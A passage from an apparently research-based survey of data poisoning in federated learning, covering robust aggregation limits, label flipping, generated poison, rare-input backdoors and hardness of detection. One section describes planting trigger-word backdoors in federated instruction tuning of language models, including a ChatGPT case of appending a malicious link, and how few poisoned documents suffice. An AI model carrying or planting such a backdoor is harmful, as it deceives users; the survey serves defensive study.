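$$\lVert \text{output} - \bar{y} \rVert \;\le\; \rho \,\max_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert$$

where $y_i$ is what client $i$ sends and $\bar{y}$ is the honest average. In words, the output may miss the honest average by at most $\rho$ times the distance of the most unusual honest client. Let $\xi$ (xi) be the largest such distance between gradients during training. The error that remains after long training is then at most of the order of $\rho^2\xi^2$. For a plain average the corresponding limit is $\delta^2A^2$, as the previous section explained, where $\delta$ is the poisoned share and $A$ the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average.

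The comparison therefore turns on whether poisoned clients lie further out than unusual honest ones. For the simple image model with $K$ classes, Peng and colleagues prove that neither $A$ nor $\xi$ can exceed $2\sqrt{K}$ times the length of a client's average picture, using the client for which that length is greatest. If every honest client holds one class that no other honest client has, $\xi$ actually reaches this order of magnitude. Honest clients are then about as far from the average as poisoned ones, and the limits become:

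| Rule | Limit on the error | Multiple of the plain average's limit, 10% poisoned | Same, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\,\xi^2$ | 10 | 3.3 |

FABA repeatedly drops the update furthest from the average. Centred clipping limits how far each update may depart from a reference point. The multiples leave out constant factors and compare guarantees, so a rule with a worse limit may still do well in practice. Peng and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee an error of lower order than $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$ without information about which clients are poisoned. A plain average achieves that order under these conditions.

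This seems to conflict with the 2024 result of Farhadkhani and colleagues, in which a robust method had the best possible order of error against poisoned data. But Peng and colleagues let the attacker change only labels, while Farhadkhani and colleagues let the attacker replace the data with anything, which puts no limit on $A$ and leaves a plain average without any guarantee.

They tested the theory on MNIST with a small neural network and ten clients, one of them poisoned. They varied how unevenly the classes were spread across clients and how many of the poisoned client's labels were wrong. They included LFighter in their comparison, the defence that Jebreel and colleagues built on their analysis of the last layer. LFighter sorts the clients' last-layer gradients into clusters and discards the cluster that looks poisoned, usually the smaller or denser one.

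| Split of classes | Labels flipped on the one client | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | None | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Nearly even | All | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Uneven | None | 94.1% | 91.3% | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| Uneven | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Extremely uneven | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Extremely uneven | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

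When the data was split extremely unevenly, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy with no attack than a plain average lost when one client flipped all its labels. The plain average was the best of the rules at every rate of flipping.

The uneven split in the middle of the table shows why it would be a mistake to simply prefer plain averaging. Flipping all the labels lowered its accuracy by almost 11 points, while FABA and LFighter kept nearly full accuracy. LFighter even did better with a poisoned client than without one, probably because it discards a group of clients in either case and picks the right group only when there is an attack.

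*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the finding to networks without a server, where clients exchange models with their neighbours. Robust rules did not consistently beat a weighted average against poisoned labels in these networks either.

The objection therefore holds for clients that share almost no classes. Divergence is then weak evidence of poisoning, and excluding the outliers can do more harm than the attack. When clients' data overlap more, as most photo app users' data probably do, a suitable rule can still detect the effect of flipping all the labels. The operator cannot look at the data, so they may not know in advance which case applies.

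### Generated poison that looks ordinary

Flipping labels is a crude way to poison data, and an attacker could instead alter the pictures and keep the labels. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators. The model produces distorted versions of the pictures on a compromised client, which then trains on them with the normal program. The attacker can change only the data, and is therefore an outsider as defined here.

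Sun, Chen and colleagues simulated 100 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked 20 of them and took a plain average of their updates. The table shows the accuracy when classes were split unevenly among the clients.

| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping, 5% of clients | PCDM, 5% | Label flipping, 30% | PCDM, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 96.9% |
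| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.3% | 86.7% | 86.6% | 84.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.6% | 72.3% | 71.6% | 68.8% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 53.4% | 52.1% | 49.7% | 41.4% | 37.2% |

PCDM did somewhat more harm than label flipping throughout, though the label flipping in this comparison changed only certain classes. VagueGAN, an older method that generates pictures with a different kind of model, did more harm than PCDM on CIFAR-100 when 30 per cent of clients were poisoned, lowering accuracy to 35.1 per cent.

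Sun, Chen and colleagues reduced each client's update to two dimensions and plotted it to see whether the poisoned updates stood out. The updates from label flipping clustered away from the honest ones. Those from VagueGAN lay among the honest updates but were suspiciously close together, because the generated pictures were too similar. The PCDM updates had about the same position and spread as the honest ones. Similarly, eight detection methods tested on Fashion-MNIST worked well against label flipping, moderately against added noise and poorly against PCDM.

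Another experiment used a larger network and three robust rules, including SignGuard, which filters updates by direction and length, and LASA, which does so separately for each layer.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PCDM on 30% of clients | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, PCDM on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.3% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 55.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 82.8% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
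| SignGuard | 89.9% | 85.3% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
| LASA | 92.0% | 85.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that PCDM is a substantial threat to all the defences they tested, but the figures are more mixed. LASA lost 6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 but less than 3 on CIFAR-100, where a plain average lost almost 11. Multi-Krum's accuracy hardly changed on either dataset, but it started so low that a plain average under attack was still more accurate. Peng and colleagues found the same problem with the trimmed mean.

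These results show that an indiscriminate attack by an outsider need not produce obviously divergent updates, but not that an attacker can do unlimited damage undetected. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which distorting the pictures more strongly lowers the accuracy further but also moves the updates away from the honest ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues found the same constraint when they varied the amount of mislabelled data, although generated pictures seem to allow more damage for an equally visible attack.

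The shares of poisoned clients were also large. Even 5 per cent is 50 times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning, and at that share PCDM caused a loss of 0.2 to 3.7 points in the first experiment. A two-dimensional plot may also hide differences in the full update. The eight detectors predate the attack, and one designed with PCDM in mind might do better. This happened with VagueGAN, whose updates researchers detected by looking for clients that were too similar to each other.

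## Targeted poisoning through mislabelled and marked examples

A targeted attack makes the shared model wrong about one class or one kind of input while its other answers stay right. For example, the animal-photo app might label dogs as cats but recognise horses and goldfish as well as before.

### Kinds of targeted attack

Most targeted data poisoning takes one of the three forms below. In the table, $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label and $y'$ the wrong label the attacker wants.

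| Kind | Change to the training data | Inputs that later go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class flipping | $(x, y) \to (x, y')$ for every picture of one class, such as all dogs | Any picture of that class |
| Backdoor with an added mark | $(x, y) \to (x+\delta, y')$, where $\delta$ is a mark such as a small yellow square | Any picture with the mark |
| Backdoor on rare inputs | $(x, y) \to (x, y')$ for an unusual kind of picture only, such as greyhounds in racing jackets | That kind of picture |

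When a backdoor responds to an added mark, the attacker can decide when the model fails by putting the mark on an input. A rare-input backdoor works on unaltered inputs, and it affects anyone who submits a matching one, such as a photo of a greyhound in a racing jacket. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, define rare inputs as those with a probability of at most $p$ among all data, where $p$ is small but above zero. They exclude inputs that could never occur because these are easier to detect.

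An outsider can attempt all three with data alone, but needs control over the labels. If an outside process certifies the labels, as a laboratory test might in a hospital, only clean-label poisoning remains. Lyu and colleagues describe this as changing the inputs imperceptibly while leaving the labels correct. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) describes one version, in which the attacker overlays a picture with a copy of one from another class, at less than half strength, and the model learns to rely on the faint copy.

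Many published backdoor attacks also scale up the poisoned update before sending it, which only an insider can do. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an outsider's attack would work.

### Flipping one class

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) is the founding study of targeted poisoning by outsiders. Fifty clients each held an equal, random share of either the CIFAR-10 photographs or the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, each trained on its data for one pass, and the server took an unweighted average of the resulting models. The poisoned clients relabelled all their pictures of one class as another.

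The main measure is recall, the percentage of test pictures of a class that the model labels correctly. With 10 per cent of clients poisoned, recall changed by the following number of percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Flip | Attacked class | Class whose label the attacker used | Other eight classes, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | −6.28 | +1.58 | 0.34 |
| Automobile → truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | 0.16 |
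| Dog → cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | 0.17 |
| Trouser → dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Coat → shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | 0.09 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | 0.20 |

Recall for birds, trucks and cats rose because the poisoned model predicted those classes more often. Since each class makes up a tenth of the test pictures, the three CIFAR-10 attacks lowered overall accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that the attack would be even harder to notice with 100 classes.

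The damage grew quickly with the share of poisoned clients. The next table gives the loss of recall, in points, for three of the flips.

| Poisoned clients | Dog → cat | Trouser → dress | Shirt → T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |

The two tables come from the same paper but differ somewhat at 10 per cent, where the loss for airplanes is 6.3 points in one and 10.2 in the other. At 2 per cent, which is a single client, the attack did no measurable harm. At 40 per cent, the model recognised almost no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent.

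A targeted attack can do more damage with two classes that the model rarely confuses than with two that it often confuses. The attack on airplanes and birds was often more damaging than the one on dogs and cats, even though the unpoisoned model mistook only 16 airplanes for birds but 200 dogs for cats. An outsider who cannot test the attack beforehand may therefore pick a poor pair by choosing classes that the model already confuses.

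Losses of 20 to 50 points with 30 per cent of clients poisoned are surprising, because 70 per cent of the dog images still had the right label. The small number of clients in each round probably explains part of the loss. When 15 of 50 clients are poisoned and the server picks five per round, poisoned clients are the majority in about 15 per cent of rounds, and the average in those rounds mostly reflects the wrong labels.

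### Poisoning early and late

If clients were poisoned only during the first 75 rounds, the model recovered soon afterwards and ended with about the same recall as a clean one. A few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 rounds longer to reach that recall. Poisoning that began after round 75 took effect at once but wore off quickly whenever the server picked fewer poisoned clients. Recall could jump by 40 to 60 points from one round to the next when the number of poisoned clients among the five picked changed by three or four.

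The finished model therefore depends heavily on which clients take part at the end of training. Tolpegin and colleagues compared runs that had at least one poisoned client in the last round with runs that had none in that round.

| Flip | Recall with a poisoned client in the last round | Recall without one |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Automobile → truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog → cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
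| Trouser → dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coat → shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

When 10 per cent of clients are poisoned, about 42 per cent of rounds include at least one of them. The average loss of 6 points for dogs therefore probably combines runs that lost around 16 points with runs that lost almost nothing.

These swings would be much smaller in a large system. If 10 per cent of clients are poisoned and a round samples five, a single poisoned client makes up a fifth of the average, twice the poisoned share of the population. At the same rate, a round of 6,500 phones would nearly always include between 600 and 700 poisoned ones, so the last round would be much like any other.

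Tolpegin and colleagues also considered attackers who make their devices available more often than honest users do. Someone who owns the phones can do this without altering the software, by leaving them charging and connected to wi-fi. Losses exceeded 20 points when at least 10 per cent of clients were poisoned and each place in a round went to a poisoned client with a probability of up to 0.9. At a probability of 0.9, however, poisoned clients supply almost the whole average, so the result is little guide to what happens when they supply only 10 per cent of it. When less than 10 per cent of clients were poisoned, higher availability made little difference because there were too few of them to fill the places.

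Similar experiments in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* confirm that late poisoning does more harm than early poisoning. The paper attributes this to neural networks' tendency to forget an old task while learning a new one. The damage lasted longer in these experiments, often for 30 to 50 rounds, possibly because poisoned clients again made up 60 to 90 per cent of the participants in each attacked round.

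A mistagged photo album is usually still on the phone during the last training rounds, so timing is less of a problem for outsiders.

### Generated pictures with wrong labels

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) replaces simple relabelling with generated pictures. It uses a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces a picture for a given label and a discriminator assesses whether the picture is real and fits the label. The attacker trains the discriminator to accept, for example, real pictures of dogs labelled "cat". The generator is trained on the discriminator's output, so when given the label "cat" it produces something like a dog. The generated pictures are therefore already mislabelled, and the attacker needs only a few real pictures to start with.

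The experiments used three collections of industrial images, showing steel defects, damaged power-line parts and surface textures. The server picked 10 of the 20 clients each round, and 40 per cent of the clients were poisoned. From round 50 to round 200, the poisoned clients trained only on generated pictures. On average, the model gave the attacker's label to 83.97 per cent of test pictures from the attacked class. (The abstract presents this figure as the improvement over older attacks, but the improvement was 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points.) Overall accuracy fell by almost 9 points, compared with more than 20 for the older attacks, including that of Tolpegin and colleagues.

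The main results use unmultiplied updates, so an outsider could in principle achieve them. But eight poisoned clients out of 20 is an extreme share, and a 9-point fall is easy to notice. The datasets had only four to six classes, which makes one ruined class hard to hide. The power-line test set had just 146 pictures, so a few of them could noticeably change the success rate.

### When averaging dilutes the poison

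In experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, poisoning ten per cent of clients was enough to damage the model's performance on a whole class. An earlier paper, *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) by Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, found that the same share could not change the label of a single picture. The attack aimed to make the shared model label one sandal from Fashion-MNIST as a sneaker. One of ten clients received up to 1,000 copies of the picture with the wrong label, some with a little noise added. This was "completely ineffective", although about 50 poisoned examples had been enough in earlier work on central training. An insider who multiplied the harmful update by ten, to cancel the averaging, succeeded within a few rounds.

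*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* cites this result to dispute the view that backdoors are a particularly stealthy threat, arguing that averaging may dilute the poison. But the experiment used an ordinary sandal with no added mark, and nine honest clients with thousands of correctly labelled sandals counteracted the poison in every round.

A rough model shows how much this pull matters. Let $s$ be the strength of a backdoor, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete). Suppose training on a poisoned client closes a fraction $a$ of the remaining gap to 1, training on an honest client removes a fraction $h$ of the existing backdoor, and a share $q$ of the updates is poisoned. Under a plain average, $s$ changes in each round by

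$$q\,a\,(1-s) - (1-q)\,h\,s$$

and comes to rest at

$$s = \frac{q\,a}{q\,a + (1-q)\,h}$$

For $a = 0.5$, this gives the following final strengths.

| Honest pull $h$ | 10% of updates poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1, halfway after 14 rounds | 1, halfway after about 140 | 1, halfway after about 1,400 |

If honest clients resist as strongly as the poisoned ones push, averaging keeps the backdoor as weak as its share of the updates. If they don't resist at all, averaging only delays it. (The numbers are invented, and real training is less regular.)

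The attack's success therefore depends on the share of wrong labels among examples of the targeted kind, rather than among all examples. Suppose 10 of 10,000 phones each hold 100 greyhounds labelled as cats, and the other phones hold 100 dogs each, of which one in a thousand is a greyhound. Half of the greyhounds then have the wrong label, although only 0.1 per cent of all dogs do. If the attacker had also added a yellow square to the mislabelled pictures, and it appeared in nobody else's photographs, every picture with the square would have the wrong label.

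Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make a model read 7s written by certain people as 1s, while still reading everyone else's 7s correctly. The test favoured the defender because honest clients kept correctly labelled 7s from those same people. The server picked 30 of 3,383 clients per round. The attack worked well when every round included an attacker, which corresponds to 3.3 per cent of clients, but its success declined once the share fell below 1 per cent. Targeting the handwriting of many people was also harder than targeting that of a few. The attackers were insiders, who multiplied their updates to cancel the averaging (about thirtyfold if clients hold equal amounts of data). An outsider with the same target and share would presumably do worse.

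The insider attack can be very effective when attackers make up a large enough share of the participants. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced it and found that after 300 rounds the model gave the attacker's answer about 88 per cent of the time, while its ordinary accuracy fell only from 94 to 92 per cent.

### Rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* was a reply to Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, and it targeted examples that honest clients rarely or never have. Its data-only attacker runs the normal training program on a mix of ordinary examples and mislabelled rare ones, so this attacker is an outsider. The other two versions of the attack require an insider because they change the training procedure or the update.

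| Data | Clients (picked per round) | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | People in certain ethnic dress | An unrelated label |
| Tweets | 1,948 (10) | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
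| Reddit comments | 80,000 (100) | Sentences about Athens | A next word that makes the sentence negative |

On CIFAR-10, the data-only attack worked well when rare pictures, of Southwest planes, made up somewhat more than half of the poisoned client's data. It was weak when the client had too few of these pictures or only these pictures. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues think earlier data-only attacks failed because they used too few rare examples. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment, for comparison, 1,000 copies were added to the client's 6,000 or so pictures, making up about 14 per cent of the total.

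The attacks were weaker in all five tasks when honest clients also held some of the rare inputs, correctly labelled. They were still fairly strong when the attacker and the honest clients each held half of these inputs, but weaker when the attacker held only a tenth. This agrees with the rough model above, in which correct examples on honest clients raise $h$.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also varied the share of attackers from 0.5 to 5 per cent. With smaller shares, the backdoor took longer to work, but it still worked if training went on long enough. In a population of 200, 0.5 per cent is one client, which the server picks once every 20 rounds on average. Even a 0.5 per cent share is five times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for data poisoning.

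With one attacker in every tenth round, the data-only version succeeded against norm bounding and a rule based on the geometric median, probably because the backdoor could build up gradually. Krum and Multi-Krum blocked it on CIFAR-10, where training on the poisoned mixture produced unusually large updates. On the tweets, only Krum blocked it. Insiders got past all the rules by keeping their updates small.

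Rare-input backdoors harm few people by design, but those people may have a lot in common, as the examples of ethnic dress and unfamiliar handwriting suggest. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues treat this as a question of fairness as well as security. They also prove that checking a model for backdoors is computationally hard in general.

### Poisoned instructions for language models

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, further training on examples of requests and good answers. In the federated version, several organisations each train on their own examples. They usually leave the large model unchanged and share only updates to a small set of added parameters, called an adapter.

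Outsiders can plant poisoned examples because organisations collect training data from users, crowd workers and public datasets. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) gives an example from ChatGPT. A user proposed a game in which the chatbot had to add a malicious link to its answer whenever a question contained a word like "Firstly". The user then asked how much the Sun weighs, beginning the question with "Firstly", and ChatGPT gave the right mass followed by the link. A company that collected this conversation as training data would acquire a backdoor example. The paper also cites estimates that an attacker could place poisoned examples in public data for no more than $100.

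In one set of experiments with an outside attacker, ten clients with similar data trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer factual questions over 100 rounds. The trigger was the word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "cf" or "tq". When a tenth of each client's examples contained the backdoor, the models gave the attacker's answer to 93 to nearly 100 per cent of questions with the trigger. When only 2 per cent of the examples contained it, the success rate was still above 70 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

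The results were very different when only some clients had poisoned data. When one client out of ten had a tenth of its examples poisoned, the attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. With four such clients, it succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The poisoned examples on those four clients made up 4 per cent of all the data, but did no more harm than 2 per cent spread evenly over all ten.

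An attacker would therefore do better to put a little poisoned data into a source that every client uses than to fill one client with it. Farhadkhani and colleagues concluded the opposite, but they considered the model's general error and clients with very different data. Here the clients had similar data and the attack was a backdoor.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, found a slower rise on another set of questions. The backdoor first became noticeable when about 2 per cent of each client's data were poisoned and became pronounced only at around 10 per cent, with a success rate of 91 to 99.8 per cent. The same group wrote both papers, and independent tests with other models and less uniform clients would be useful.

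### Would 250 documents be enough?

These figures are all percentages, which may be the wrong measure for language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested centrally trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model. The largest training set was over 40 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned share of the data fell by the same factor, but this did not protect the model. Smaller experiments on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) showed the same pattern.

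The finding should carry over directly if every client takes just one step per round, because federated training can then match central training, as McMahan and colleagues pointed out. In that case, averaging gives no protection, and it doesn't matter which clients hold the 250 documents.

Real clients take many training steps between averages, which may weaken an attack through a single client. The client's copy of the model may learn the backdoor from the first few dozen documents, after which the others add almost nothing to the update. The server then divides that update by the number of clients. In central training, by contrast, all 250 documents act on the same model. This difference would help explain why one poisoned client in ten achieved so little in Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiments, although honest training that erased the backdoor between rounds, or stopping after only 100 rounds,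 may also have contributed.

Poisoning through phones is also harder because not every phone is selected for training. If 250 phones in the Japanese Gboard run had each held one poisoned document, only about 60 of those documents would have entered training.

The number of poisoned updates needed also depends on the size of the rounds. In the rough model with no honest pull, a backdoor reaches half strength after about 1.4 times as many poisoned updates as there are clients per round. That is 14 updates for rounds of 10 clients and about 9,000 for rounds of 6,500. The total number of clean clients does not affect this, so the number needed could stay nearly constant as a federation grows, as long as its rounds stay the same size. In the Gboard run, 9,000 updates would be 0.05 per cent of the 19.5 million total. But these estimates assume that honest training never weakens the backdoor. With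 $h = 0.01$, the same share of poisoned updates would leave it at a strength of about 0.02.

So the finding probably carries over best to poisoned documents in a public source that many organisations draw from, and least to documents held by a single client. Neither of the federated studies tests this, because both vary the poisoned share rather than the number of poisoned examples in training sets of different sizes. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean clients.

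## Why targeted poisoning is hard to spot

The usual case for thinking that targeted poisoning is hard to spot rests on four claims:

- A client with a few wrong labels sends an almost ordinary update.
- The finished model does about as well as before on standard tests.
- Honest clients with rare data look much like poisoned ones.
- No efficient method can find every backdoor in a finished model.

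Each claim holds in some circumstances. But several detection methods have separated poisoned updates from honest ones, at least when clients hold similar data.

### An almost ordinary update

In the one-parameter dog model used earlier, a correctly labelled dog had a gradient of −0.1 and a dog labelled "cat" had one of +0.9. If a client has flipped 2 per cent of its labels, its average gradient is

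$$0.98 \times (-0.1) + 0.02 \times 0.9 = -0.08$$

An honest client's average is −0.10, which has the same sign as the poisoned client's average and is nearly the same size. Since training moves against the gradient, the poisoned client's update would be +0.08. That is well within the range of the six honest updates in the earlier comparison of robust rules, which ran from +0.04 to +0.14.

| Labels flipped on the client | Average gradient |
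|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| 2% | −0.08 |
| 10% | 0.00 |
| 50% | +0.40 |
| All | +0.90 |

However, this calculation treats all the client's pictures as if they acted on one parameter. The last layer of a real model has separate parameters for each class. Suppose a client holds equal numbers of pictures from ten classes and flips only dog labels. Flipping 2 per cent of all its labels then means flipping a fifth of the dog labels, and the dog pictures' average contribution to the "dog" parameters is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = +0.10, which is as large as an honest contribution but has the opposite sign. An update that looks ordinary overall can therefore still stand out in the parameters for one class.

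An attacker who flips so few labels on a single client may also achieve very little. The data-only attack on Southwest planes, for example, needed a far larger share of poisoned pictures and produced unusually large updates. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* likewise reports that poisoned updates were consistently larger than honest ones in a simulation where the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round. The difference was clearest late in training, when honest updates had shrunk towards zero.

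The exception is poison in a source that every client uses, as when Zhao, Hu and Liu planted a backdoor by poisoning 2 per cent of every client's data. No client differed from the others, so comparing them would not have revealed the attack.

### Tests that miss the damage

The next table gives figures from *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* for attacks that relabelled one class on 10 per cent of clients. The F1 score combines how many pictures of a class the model correctly identifies with how often it is right when it predicts that class.

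| Data, and the label the attacker used | Attacked class, no attack | Attacked class, poisoned | Other classes, no attack | Other classes, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ankle boot | 97.0% | 44.9% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, truck | 88.1% | 50.3% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10, cat | 78.4% | 40.3% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Photographs of faces, Tiger Woods | 70.6% | 51.1% | 69.4% | 69.3% |

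The other classes hardly changed, but how well this hides the attack depends on the number of classes. With ten equally common classes, a 52-point fall in one lowers overall accuracy by about 5 points, which an operator with a reliable baseline would notice. With 100 classes, the same fall would lower it by only about half a point.

An operator who reports results separately for each class would notice class flipping in either case. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, so the standard error of one class's recall is about 1.3 points when recall is near 80 per cent. Even the 6-point loss that Tolpegin and colleagues measured with 10 per cent of clients poisoned should be visible against a clean earlier version of the model. Class flipping is hard to spot this way only if the operator lacks labelled test pictures or a trustworthy baseline.

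Backdoors are hard to spot because the operator would have to test the inputs that trigger them. A standard test set contains no pictures with the attacker's mark, and CIFAR-10 has no Southwest Airlines planes. Suppose one photograph in 100,000 shows a greyhound in a racing jacket. A random test set of 10,000 photographs has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one. If it did, and the model got that picture wrong, the mistake would be hard to notice among the 1,500 others that a model with 85 per cent accuracy makes.

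The server could test each update before accepting it, and reject any that lowers accuracy on a trusted set of examples. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tried this on handwritten digits. Ten honest clients each held examples of a different digit, and five poisoned clients held 1s labelled as 7s. Every client except the honest one with the 1s received a negative score, so the test would have rejected nine of the ten honest clients along with the attackers. A client with only 4s makes the model slightly worse at the other digits, even though its labels are correct.

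### Honest clients with rare data

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues tested how robust aggregation rules treat honest clients with unusual pictures. They split photographs of Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest clients, then counted how often Krum and Multi-Krum accepted each client's update. Krum never accepted an update from a client with these photographs, honest or not. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several honest clients with the photographs took part in the same round.

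In another experiment, 90 clients held similar CIFAR-10 data, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes. The Krum defence kept out the attacker's backdoor but also rejected this client, and the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned to recognise them but also acquired the backdoor. Krum is an extreme case, but adding random noise to the shared model had a similar side effect, even though it excludes no clients. The noise weakened the backdoor, but at higher levels it reduced accuracy more on Southwest planes than on ordinary ones.

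An attacker who poisons only their own data can hand over the whole dataset and prove that their device performed the training correctly. In content moderation or language processing, where there may be no agreed right answer, they can also insist that the data express their honest opinion. In a 2022 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that ignoring such data as outliers may be unethical because it amounts to rejecting the views of minorities.

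The objection is strongest when labels record judgements, such as whether a comment is abusive. A dog tagged "cat" is an error, but the server cannot distinguish such an error from a minority opinion or a correct label on an unusual picture, so a strict filter will exclude some of each. Accepting every outlier may not protect minorities either. A backdoor that makes the model fail on people in a certain ethnic dress harms the same people whose data a filter would probably discard.

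### What the hardness proofs rule out

Wang and colleagues also studied whether a defender can find a backdoor in a finished model. They assume, generously, that the defender has both the model $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct answer for every input. They define a backdoor as any input $x$, with values between 0 and 1, for which $f(x) \neq g(x)$. They prove that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard when $f$ is a ReLU network, a common kind of neural network whose units output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. A fast method that worked for every such network could also be used to solve many other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

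The proof starts from one of these problems, 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of $m$ clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c". Wang and colleagues build a network in which one part, $c_i$, outputs 1 if clause $i$ is satisfied and 0 if it is not. The whole network computes

$$f(x) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(x) - m + 1\Bigr)$$

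If all the clauses are satisfied, the sum is $m$ and the output is 1; otherwise the sum is at most $m-1$ and the output is 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 make no difference, because rounding them to the nearer end never turns a positive output into zero. If $g$ is zero everywhere, the network differs from $g$ somewhere exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a method that could always detect the difference would also solve 3-SAT.

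This result concerns the worst case and leaves open whether backdoors are hard to find in networks trained on photographs. An outsider could hardly make such a network encode a logic puzzle by mislabelling photographs. The definition also counts every error as a backdoor. An image model with 85 per cent accuracy makes errors anyway, and the practical difficulty is telling which ones an attacker planted. The proof also covers only the finished model, whereas a server may have the updates from every round.

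A second result covers searches that use gradients, as many practical methods do. Wang and colleagues describe two simple networks that agree everywhere except in a tiny region. Both are flat outside that region, so gradients there can't guide a search. In their example, $f$ is always zero and $g$ is positive when the average pixel value exceeds one half. Half of all random pictures meet that condition, so the region isn't tiny, but raising the threshold to three quarters fixes the error. The share of random pictures above the threshold is then at most $e^{-n/8}$ for $n$ pixels, or about four in a million for 100 pixels. However, real photographs are not random pixels, and a defender who tried an all-white picture would find the difference immediately.

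Their remaining theorem connects backdoors with adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Suppose that for each of $k$ chosen inputs there is an alteration shorter than $\varepsilon$ that produces the wrong answer the attacker wants. Then changing the weights of a single layer by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

makes the model give those wrong answers to the unaltered inputs, while its answers to the other examples stay the same. Here $\rho$ (rho) measures how distinct the layer's responses to the examples are. The theorem applies to fully connected ReLU networks with limited weights, and the layer must have at least as many units as there are examples, which would mean 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set.

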